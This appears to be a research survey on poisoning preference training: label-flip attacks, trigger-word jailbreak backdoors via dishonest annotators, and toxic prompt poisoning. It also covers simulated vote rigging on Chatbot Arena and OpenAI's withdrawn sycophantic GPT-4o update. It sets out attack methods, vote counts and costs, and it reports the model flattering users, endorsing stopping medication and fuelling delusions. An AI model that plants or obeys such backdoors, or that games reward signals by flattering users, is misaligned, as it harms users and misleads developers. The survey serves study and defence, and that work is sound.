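*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used label flips to make a model write longer answers. Providers often charge by the token, the fragment of text that a model writes at each step, so longer answers cost customers more. The researchers wanted the model to remain safe, since a loss of safety would expose the attack. Their method, RankPoison, starts with the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, keeps those whose two answers get almost equal scores from a clean reward model, and flips the labels of those with the largest difference in length.

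In one experiment, researchers flipped 5% of the labels (roughly 16,500) in a safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs, then trained LLaMA-7B with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

| Version | Average answer length, in tokens | Longer than the clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 | n/a | 7.4% |
| Random flips among pairs where the shorter answer had won | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
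| RankPoison | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |

RankPoison lengthened answers by about a third with a modest loss of safety. The attacker needs the whole dataset and a reward model trained on clean data to choose which labels to flip, and a chat user has neither. The random flips are closer to what a group of users could do by always voting for the longer answer, but they had a smaller effect on length and did more damage to safety. Casting 16,500 votes at 30 seconds each would take one person about 138 hours.

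Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how to choose the fewest flips that would steer DPO towards a model of the attacker's choice. They used a simplified model, called log-linear, in which a fixed list of numbers $\psi(x,y)$ describes each answer and training adjusts only how much each number counts:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\psi(x,y')\cdot\theta\big)}$$

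Training moves the weights $\theta$ against the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, until the gradient is zero. For one pair, let $\Delta\psi$ be the winner's list minus the loser's, and let $q$ be the probability that the current model assigns to the recorded vote. The pair contributes $-\beta(1-q)\,\Delta\psi$ to the gradient. If the attacker flips the label, it contributes $\beta q\,\Delta\psi$ instead. The flip has therefore changed the gradient by

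$$\beta q\,\Delta\psi + \beta(1-q)\,\Delta\psi = \beta\,\Delta\psi$$

Because $q$ cancels out, the effect of a flip doesn't depend on how far training has progressed. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of flipping each pair in advance and look for a set of flips that together make the gradient zero at the desired weights. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. For this reason, Yang and colleagues also tried a greedy method, which picks the flip that best matches the remaining gap, subtracts its effect and repeats.

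In a test on 50 pairs from the Stanford dataset, the shortcut took well under a millisecond to find all seven flips that the researchers had used to define the target. The retrained model ended up about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the target. This tested the algorithm more than the danger, because seven flips were 14% of the data, the researchers knew that a solution existed, and they measured differences in probabilities rather than the text of a chat assistant's answers. The attacker also needs to know every pair and how the model represents it, so someone who sees only a chat window can't use the method. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the same property in a training method that limits the damage from flipped labels.

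### Voting as an annotator

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a dishonest annotator hired by a company to make its model safer. The annotator writes a harmful request, adds a secret word, and picks the more harmful of two answers from the model. The aim is a model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain the word.

The researchers simulated the attack by adding the word to prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness data and reversing the preferences. They then trained Llama 2 reward models and chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The reward models were easy to corrupt. After training on 212 poisoned conversations, 0.5% of the data, the smaller reward model preferred the safer answer in only 43% of test pairs containing the word, down from 73%. It remained as accurate as before on pairs without the word.

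The chat model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, which is about 2,100 conversations, or 18 hours of voting at 30 seconds each. It then also worked on topics that the poisoned examples hadn't covered. A backdoor for a single harmful topic needed 3%. Rando and Tramèr attribute the chat model's greater resistance partly to the attacker's lack of control over what it writes during reinforcement learning. Even if the reward model would score a harmful answer highly, the chat model has to produce one first.

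Like a chat user who receives a side-by-side comparison, this annotator writes the prompt and chooses between two answers from the model. But annotators saw answers from models that hadn't finished safety training, so one of the two was often harmful. A released assistant would often refuse twice, leaving the user nothing harmful to pick. The attack also assumes that the company reuses the annotator's prompts for reinforcement learning and doesn't check the votes. And 5% is a large share for an outsider to supply, since it would be 125,000 ratings a day if ChatGPT receives an estimated 2.5 million.

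DPO removes the reward model stage that protected the chat model, so each preference pair changes the chat model's weights directly. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment? Maybe more so than you think* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) compares poisoning attacks on DPO in several scenarios. Fu and colleagues also showed that poisoning 3% of the pairs can create a backdoor in a model trained with DPO, although learning to mention Tesla is much easier than learning to abandon safety training.

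### Supplying only prompts

Users can influence training without rating any answers if the company reuses their prompts for reinforcement learning. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for prompts that would make this process reward toxic answers.

Chen and colleagues wanted to make a model more toxic whenever a certain name appears, such as a politician's. An insulting answer normally earns a low reward, so they searched for prompts whose answers were toxic but still scored well with a stand-in reward model. In a more elaborate version, the attacker puts a toxic sentence into the prompt, together with the name and a string of characters that a search program has tuned to make the model repeat the sentence. Chen and colleagues tuned these strings on GPT-2, an old open model from OpenAI, so the attacker doesn't need access to the target model's weights.

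With 1% of 4,000 training prompts poisoned, the elaborate version raised the toxicity score of Llama-2-chat's answers to 0.254 when the name was present. The score was 0.078 when the name was absent, and the original model scored between 0.07 and 0.08 in both cases. The researchers estimate that two to ten people could supply 1% of the prompts, based on the average number of prompts each user contributed to InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

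The rest of the results make the 1% figure look less reliable. The toxicity score was 0.179 with 5% poisoned and only 0.217 with 50%. If the attack worked as intended, more poison should generally have had more effect, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the result. In one of the two datasets, randomly chosen prompts containing the name raised toxicity as much as the designed ones did on the smallest model, which has 125 million weights.

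Every chat user has the access this attack requires, but the effect might not carry over to deployed assistants. The rewards came from ready-made classifiers for hate speech, toxic comments and sentiment, and a reward model trained on people's judgments might be harder to fool. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that success depends on how well the reward model detects toxicity. The tuned strings also look like gibberish, so a company could filter them out. Still, the experiment shows that ignoring thumbs ratings doesn't fully protect a company that keeps training on its users' prompts.

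### What each attacker controls

| Experiment | Prompt | Answers | Vote | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | From the dataset | Attacker, using a language model | Attacker | 1% or 4.6% |
| Fu and colleagues, inserted names | From the dataset, plus a trigger | Attacker rewrites the preferred one | Attacker | 3% |
| Fu and colleagues, worse answers | From the dataset, plus a trigger | From the dataset | Attacker reverses it | 5% |
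| Wang and colleagues | From the dataset | From the dataset | Attacker reverses it | 5% |
| Yang and colleagues | From the dataset | From the dataset | Attacker reverses it | 14% in the 50-pair test |
| Rando and Tramèr | Attacker | Model | Attacker | 5%, or 3% for one topic |
| Hilel and colleagues | Attacker | Model | Attacker | 10% in the basic design |
| Chen and colleagues | Attacker | Model | Automatic classifier | 1% |

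The shares of poisoned data don't rise steadily as the attacker's control shrinks, because the attacks have very different goals. Adding a brand name to an answer takes less poisoned data than overturning a model's refusals. The percentages also come from datasets of very different sizes, so comparing them makes sense only if an attack's success depends on the poisoned share.

### Does the number or the share matter?

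Five percent of the data in Rando and Tramèr's experiment was about 2,100 votes, which one determined person could cast. If an attack always needs 5% of the data, big companies are fairly safe from individuals, but not if 2,100 votes are enough for a dataset of any size.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents. They found evidence that an attack needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents even when the amount of clean text grows.

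*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses preference training mathematically, and its result seems to point the other way. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number of misleading pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

Suppose people compare a true and a false answer to one question, and training continues until the model's preferences match the votes. Honest users choose the true answer nine times out of ten. If 1,000 of them vote, the true answer leads 900 to 100, and an attacker needs 800 votes for the false answer to produce a tie. If 10,000 vote, the attacker needs 8,000, which is ten times as many votes but the same share of the total. But if nobody else votes on the question, as with the wag, the attacker doesn't need more votes as the honest data on other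 questions grows.

Yang and colleagues' formula for label flips makes the same point for a whole model. The attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. Here $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the weights the attacker wants, summed over the dataset, and $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ is its length. It measures how strongly the honest data would pull the model away from those weights. One flip can offset at most $2\beta$ of this, because the lists $\psi$ have a length of at most 1 and two of them can differ by at most 2. If the dataset doubles and the new pairs oppose the attacker as strongly as the old ones, $g^\dagger$ doubles and so does the minimum number of flips. New pairs that have nothing to do with the attacker's goal don't raise it. In that case only the penalty for moving away from the starting weights holds the model back, and this doesn't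 grow unless the company strengthens the penalty as it collects more data.

The two results are compatible because they concern different attacks. Nika and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to impose a complete target policy, meaning a chosen probability for every answer to every prompt. Much of the honest data will train the model against such a change. Their result also relies on the log-linear model and on training that reaches the optimum, whereas companies often stop after one or a few passes over the data. By contrast, a person who poisons pretraining data writes the whole poisoned document. If the planted behaviour depends on a phrase that ordinary documents never contain, hardly any clean text will train the model against it.

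Rating attacks can resemble either case, and the experiments on preference data don't show which is more typical. Rando and Tramèr think the share of poisoned data matters more than the total number of poisoned prompts. Two passes through data with 3% poisoned exposed the chat model to more poisoned prompts than one pass with 5%, but the backdoor was weaker. This is limited evidence, since the second pass repeated old prompts instead of adding new ones.

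Baumgärtner and colleagues' results fit a fixed number of poisoned pairs somewhat better than a fixed share. Their Reddit dataset was eight times the size of the Anthropic one but had only 1.75 times as many poisoned pairs, yet their reward models scored the poisoned answers higher about as often on both (90% and 88% of the time). However, the Reddit attack had less to change, because a clean reward model trained on that data already scored the machine-written answers higher 65% of the time, compared with 22% on the Anthropic data.

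*PoisonBench* reports its effects by share. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, Fu and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poisoning ratio. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.2, so they rise from 0.06% with no poison to about 4.5% at a ratio of 3%. The researchers conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. Their formula suggests otherwise for very small amounts. At a ratio of 0.1%, the mentions would rise only from about 0.061% to 0.070%. Since the researchers varied the ratio within a dataset of fixed size, the number and the share changed together, and the formula can't show which one caused the effect.

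The most direct test would keep the number of dishonest votes fixed while the honest data grows. Hilel and colleagues did this on a small scale, and their fake headlines were still nearly as effective when honest examples outnumbered poisoned ones a hundred to one.

It isn't always obvious from an attack's subject whether honest data will counteract it, though. Rando and Tramèr's secret word was absent from the clean data, yet a few hundred examples corrupted only the reward model, not the chat model. The clean data was full of harmful requests for which people had preferred the safer answer, and the chat model probably learned to give safer answers whether or not the secret word was present. Honest data may therefore strongly counteract an attempt to undo something a model learned from thousands of honest votes, even if the attacker uses a trigger that nobody else uses.

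## Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can send a prompt to two AI models, read both answers without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). It was later known as LMArena and is now called Arena.

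Unlike ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons, those on Arena are between models from many companies. A high rank brings publicity, customers and investment, which gives developers a motive to cheat. Arena has published large collections of past votes, so researchers can add dishonest votes to a copy and recompute the ranking without affecting the real one. Nearly everything known about rigging Arena comes from such simulations.

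### How votes become a ranking

For each prompt, Arena picks two models at random. The user can prefer either answer or call a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. This makes the same assumption that reward models make about side-by-side choices, except that each language model gets one score for all its answers:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

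Here $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two models' ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead only 51.4%. Arena chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. Since only differences between ratings matter, Arena fixes one older model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114 points.

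Suppose each pair of three models, Target, Rival and Third, has met 100 times. Rival has beaten Target 52–48, and both have beaten Third 60–40. The best-fitting ratings put Rival about 9 points ahead of Target. Five extra votes for Target over Rival would reverse their order. Seven extra votes for Third over Rival would also reverse it, even though none involves Target. They lower Rival's rating and raise Third's, which makes Target's wins over Third count for more.

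Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace this weakness to the Borda count, an election method in which a candidate earns a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Earlier work showed that a Bradley-Terry ranking amounts to a Borda count. Kiribati uses the method in some elections, and people there have manipulated it by voting strategically and nominating extra candidates.

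### Working out which model wrote an answer

Arena's main protection against rigged votes is anonymity, because a cheat has to know which model wrote each answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways around it on 22 models. One was to ask "Who are you?", which often worked, but most models gave only a family name such as "Llama", and Arena already threw out votes when an answer mentioned the model's name.

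The researchers had more success with a statistical method. They collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt, then trained a simple classifier for each pair of prompt and target model to recognise the target's answers by their words. For the seven models they report in detail, the classifiers were right 92–96% of the time on English prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. With the best prompts, often mathematics, code or questions in other languages, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models. Collecting the answers for 200 prompts cost at most $440.

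In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) took on the harder task of identifying which of 25 models had written an answer. Their classifier was right 79% of the time on prompts it had not seen in training. They also tested it on real answers from Arena, using 120 prompts for each of three models, and it identified 328 of the 360 answers correctly. This test was the only part of either study that used the live site, and neither team cast a rigged vote there.

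Newer models are harder to tell apart by their vocabulary. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) found that a method based on word counts identified GPT-4o's answer in a pair only 71% of the time on Arena prompts. They then trained a small language model to score the target model's answers above other models' answers. The training included imitations written by a model they had trained to copy the target. This raised accuracy to 91% for GPT-4o, 95% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy barely fell when they hid the prompt from the detector, so the answers alone contain recognisable patterns. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) raises the same concern about image generators and their rankings.

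### How many votes it takes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated an attacker who recognises the target 95% of the time, votes for it whenever it appears, and otherwise doesn't vote. They added these votes to about 1.67 million real ones. Cho and Kim used a newer collection of about 140,000 votes and also simulated an attacker who votes against the top three models.

| Study | Model and move | Votes cast | Comparisons opened |
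|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | Llama-13B, 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |
| Cho and Kim, votes for the target only | o3, 5th to 1st | 1,618 | 45,800 |
| Cho and Kim, also against the top three | o3, 5th to 1st | 3,066 | 22,200 |

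The last column matters more than the number of votes. With 129 models on the list, a given model appears in about one comparison in 65, and the attacker has to submit a prompt each time to check whether it is there. At 30 seconds each, 206,000 comparisons would take a person about 1,700 hours, so a serious attack would need a script.

Min and colleagues avoid this waste by voting in almost every comparison. Their program identifies both models, works out how each possible vote would change the gap between the target and the model one place above it, and casts the one that helps the target most. In an idealised simulation in which the attacker always knew the models' names, 20,000 votes raised the target by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. The target rose 5 or 6 places even if the site never showed it. The researchers write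 in their abstract that only hundreds of votes are needed, but these larger gains took thousands.

A more realistic simulation used the imperfect classifier on 25 models and about 23,000 votes. The full method raised the target model 5 places on average, and a version that needs only the public ratings raised it 3. Voting only for the target raised it less than 2 places, even with perfect recognition.

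Cho and Kim's results also suggest that the choice of votes matters more than the quality of the detector. Moving o3, an OpenAI model, from fifth to first place took 22,200 comparisons with their own detector and 21,800 with one of the simple word-based detectors. Adding votes against the top three models halved the number of comparisons needed.

An attacker can change a model's ranking without casting a single dishonest vote. Fleisig and colleagues looked for a language in which each model did unusually well, then added more comparisons in that language with their original outcomes. Extra prompts in Hungarian moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. On real sites, a developer's supporters could do this by asking questions that suit its model and voting sincerely. The researchers also raised a model's ranking by adding up to ten copies of another model that it usually beats. Each method moved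 some models by up to 15 places, and the two together by up to 45, although most models moved far less. The researchers limited the attacks to about 10,000 extra votes or prompts, a large share for a collection of 100,000.

The number of votes an attacker needs grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Moving a model up two or three places took under 2,000 votes out of 100,000. At the same share, it would take up to 100,000 votes on Arena's text ranking, which has more than 5 million. Arena's coding and search rankings have only about 100,000 votes each, so they would be much easier targets. Honest votes weaken the attack on Arena because each one helps determine the ratings of the same few hundred models. By contrast, in *LLM Hypnosis*, extra honest ratings on other subjects barely weakened the attack involving an invented animal.

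The number of votes needed also depends on the rating gap to the next model. In Huang, Nasr and colleagues' simulation, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up one place took 322 votes, while moving it up two took 2,367.

### The top places can depend on a handful of votes

Leading models are sometimes so close that their order means little. Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model in a published collection of 57,477 votes. Removing two was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. By contrast, changing the winner of MT-bench, where experts judge answers to 80 carefully chosen questions, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

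An outsider can add votes but can't delete them. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that adding nine well-chosen votes to the same collection would change which model ranks first, as would reversing three existing votes. But the attacker doesn't choose the pairings, and with 64 models drawn evenly, any particular pair comes up about once in 2,000 comparisons.

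Arena also publishes ranks that allow for statistical uncertainty, so two nearly equal models can share a place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that putting one model clearly above another took, on average, about 13 times as many changes as reversing the order of their estimated ratings. Readers who treat close models as tied are therefore harder to fool, but a company can still advertise first place.

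Careless voters can also distort the ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### Countermeasures and the operators' reply

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Arena about the problem in August 2024, and Min and colleagues contacted it the following month. Arena's operators gave the first team a simulation platform, and several operators became co-authors of that team's paper. In a note in the paper, published in January 2025, the operators say they were not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The site already used Cloudflare's bot protection, limited how much one user could do, and searched for suspicious voters. The operators were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots.

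The researchers estimated how much such measures would cost an attacker:

$$\text{cost} = \lceil N/m \rceil\, c_{\text{account}} + N\, c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

$N$ is the number of actions the attack needs, $m$ is the number allowed per account, and the three $c$ terms are the prices of an account, an action and the detector. Without defences, the attacker needs only one free account and pays only the $440 for the detector. Logins raise $c_{\text{account}}$, and rate limits lower $m$. If the site rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would have to train a new detector for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, and the 206,000 comparisons in the table would cost about $450,000. But the detectors built by Min and colleagues and by Cho and Kim also work on new prompts, so rejecting repeated prompts would add much less to the cost today.

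Huang, Nasr and colleagues also designed a statistical test for dishonest voters. It calculates how probable a user's votes would be if the user had ordinary preferences, and flags the user if fewer than 1% of simulated honest voters look as unusual. The test catches an attacker who always votes for one model and otherwise votes at random, but misses one who follows the public ranking in the other comparisons. To catch the second kind, the researchers propose publishing slightly wrong ratings, so that the votes of someone copying them differ from those of honest users. Adding more noise to the ratings catches more attackers but makes the public ranking less accurate for everyone else.

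Min and colleagues measured several defences against their own attacks:

- Suspending anyone who gave the same vote 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. Voting at random in those comparisons gets around it.
- The test for unusual voters also caught their strongest attack. When the attacker cast about 20% ordinary votes, though, detection fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its gain. The version that uses only public ratings was hard to detect from the start.
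- Throwing out votes against any model that the ratings gave more than a 70% chance of winning still left the attacks with gains of 6 or 7 places, down from about 10. This filter would also discard many honest votes, since a model with a 70% chance should lose three times in ten.

Fleisig and colleagues propose changing the formula so that wins by strong models count for more. With this change, the largest gain from adding copies of other models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. To counter people who flood the site with favourable prompts, they suggest grouping similar prompts and weighting each group equally. They also recommend stopping users from opening many comparisons without voting, and say checking for suspicious voters may require verified logins. Arena's site now offers accounts, but these help against rigging only if voting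 requires them.

### How Arena votes reach preference training

A rigged ranking mostly misleads readers, but rigged votes can also affect models trained on them. Arena's published collections include the prompt, both answers and the user's choice, which is the format used for DPO and for training reward models. One collection of 100,000 votes has a licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they give credit. A developer who trains a reward model on such a collection also trains it on any dishonest votes that Arena failed to remove.

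The studies measured changes in rank, not the effect of rigged votes on a trained model. Rigged votes for one model would probably teach a reward model to prefer that model's style. The 3,066 votes that took o3 to first place would make up about 2% of the collection once added. Other researchers have changed models with a similar share of poisoned preference data, but they wrote or altered the training examples themselves.

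Someone could also try the coin-flip attack on Arena. Arena removes duplicate prompts, so the attacker would have to vary the wording, and no one seems to have tested whether this would work.

Companies can also learn from Arena without training on its votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues write that leading developers, such as Meta with Llama 3 and Alibaba with Qwen2.5-Coder, use such platforms to evaluate and design models. Since September 2025, Arena has sold a service called AI Evaluations, which uses people's feedback to show customers where models are strong or weak. According to IT之家, the service also supplies traceable test samples to help customers improve their models. A lab that fixes the weaknesses voters point out is indirectly training on their preferences.

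A developer can also test several versions privately and publish only the one voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study that Fleisig and colleagues discuss, argues that private testing and unequal access to Arena's data favour some companies. Arena has published a response, and the extent of the problem remains disputed.

Voters respond to presentation as well as quality, so Arena offers rankings that adjust for the length and style of answers. In 2025 it added an adjustment for sentiment. These adjustments don't stop rigging. In Min and colleagues' simulation, the attacks still raised the target model by an average of 4 places on the length-adjusted ranking.

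### Arena in 2026

Annualised revenue from Arena's AI Evaluations reached $100 million in June 2026, and in October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, nearly twice its January valuation. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that the site attracts tens of millions of visitors a month. Arena has also added an alignment ranking, based on whether models do things the user didn't ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task.

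The incentive to cheat has therefore grown, but the main text ranking has also become harder to move. None of these studies documents a real rigging campaign, and the operators' statement that they knew of none is almost two years old. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues, whose study appeared in November 2026, did not test their methods on the live rankings. It is therefore unknown how well Arena's current defences would stop a determined attacker.

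## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, withdrawn for flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Honest user feedback contributed to the problem, whereas the Chatbot Arena studies simulated dishonest votes. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and most of them got GPT-4o, its default model. OpenAI then explained in unusual detail how the problem had happened.

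### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that it had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality.

Users soon noticed that ChatGPT praised almost anything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised.

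Other answers were more dangerous. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication and, over an hour's conversation, began insisting that one of them was a messenger from God. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's staff watched the early reactions over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the update had gone wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, a set of instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) compared the old and new versions, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old version told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, initially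 blamed the old system prompt, but the company later said the wording about vibes had not caused the problem.

The new prompt was a stopgap. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began returning all users to an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The company published a short explanation on Tuesday and a much longer one on Friday 2 May.

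### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs rating records how someone feels when they read an answer, and people can enjoy praise for a bad plan until they act on it.

According to the longer post, OpenAI usually develops many small changes separately, tests each, and combines them into one update. This time the changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Memory lets ChatGPT draw on what it knows about a user from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to suspect that together they had tipped the model into sycophancy.

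The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say what the primary signal measures, how much weight each signal had, or how fresher data might have contributed.

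The company did not describe how it turned ratings into rewards either. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the machine-learning researcher Lambert (2025) guessed that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to exploit. In Lambert's view, reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to increase whichever is easiest to increase, and praise is easier to produce than a correct answer to a hard question.

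### How a small weight can reverse a preference

An invented example shows how a new signal can undo an old safeguard. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the frank answer 0.70 and the flattering one 0.60. The signal based on ratings scores them 0.50 and 0.80. Training uses the total

$$R = m + w\,t$$

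where $m$ is the main score, $t$ is the ratings score and $w$ is the weight on ratings, with the weight on the main signal set to 1. The flattering answer gets the higher total when

$$0.60 + 0.80\,w > 0.70 + 0.50\,w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

At that point the ratings have a quarter of the total weight (1/3 out of 4/3). They can still determine the outcome because the two answers differ by 0.30 on ratings and by 0.10 on the main signal. An engineer who looked only at the weights would think the main signal determined the outcome.

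The flip matters less than it seems, because the model can become more flattering well before it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of preference training in which the trained model's probability for an answer is its old probability multiplied by $e^{kR}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The constant $k$ measures how hard training pushes for reward. With two possible answers, the odds of flattery change as follows:

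$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{k(0.30\,w - 0.10)}$$

Suppose the model flattered 20% of the time before training, so the old odds were 0.25, and let $k$ be 20.

| Weight on ratings, $w$ | Answer with the higher total | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Frank | 3% |
| 0.2 | Frank | 10% |
| 1/3 | Tie | 20% |
| 0.5 | Flattering | 40% |
| 1 | Flattering | 93% |

Without the ratings, training would have cut flattery from 20% to 3%, so the main signal was suppressing flattery. A weight of 0.2 leaves the frank answer ahead but makes flattery three times as common as it would be without the ratings. At a weight of 0.5, training harder by raising $k$ from 20 to 60 increases flattery from 40% to 83%, even with the same ratings.

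Real training only approximates this formula, but Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern with real reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set led to more agreement, while on the rest it led to less.

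Thumbs ratings may be particularly prone to rewarding sycophancy because the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested after the incident that sycophancy probably results from having the same person do both. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this is because a user who holds a false belief tends to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent annotator may not hold that belief. They did not test this.

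### The test that users passed on to everyone else

Ratings also influenced the decision to launch. Engineers had built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, which employees came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

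OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tries out each new version in what the company calls a "vibe check". One member said that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI describes these warnings more mildly. It says that some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, while some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and that nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI launched the update because the test users liked it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong call.

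The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on the same users' approval. A model that has learned to earn more thumbs-up will probably do better in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. In Meta's experience with hearts, the reward model's scores almost perfectly predicted the results of such tests. Return visits were a separate measure, but people may well come back to a chat assistant because it flatters them.

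OpenAI's other tests looked good, but none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy, so it had no measurement to weigh against the users' approval. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The reaction after the launch was very different from the A/B test result, possibly because people in the test saw only their own conversations, in which a compliment can seem deserved. After the release, users posted the most absurd answers and asked ChatGPT ridiculous questions to see what it would praise. The vocal critics also differed from the typical test user, so the test may have measured average approval correctly but missed the harm.

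### How much the ratings explain

OpenAI could have separated the possible causes by training versions of the update that each left out one change, then measuring how much each version flattered users. It has published no such experiment. Its longer post gives an early assessment that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. This is the strongest evidence that ratings were the main cause. But liked conversations could include those chosen in side-by-side comparisons, and the reporters don't describe how the teams reached their conclusion.

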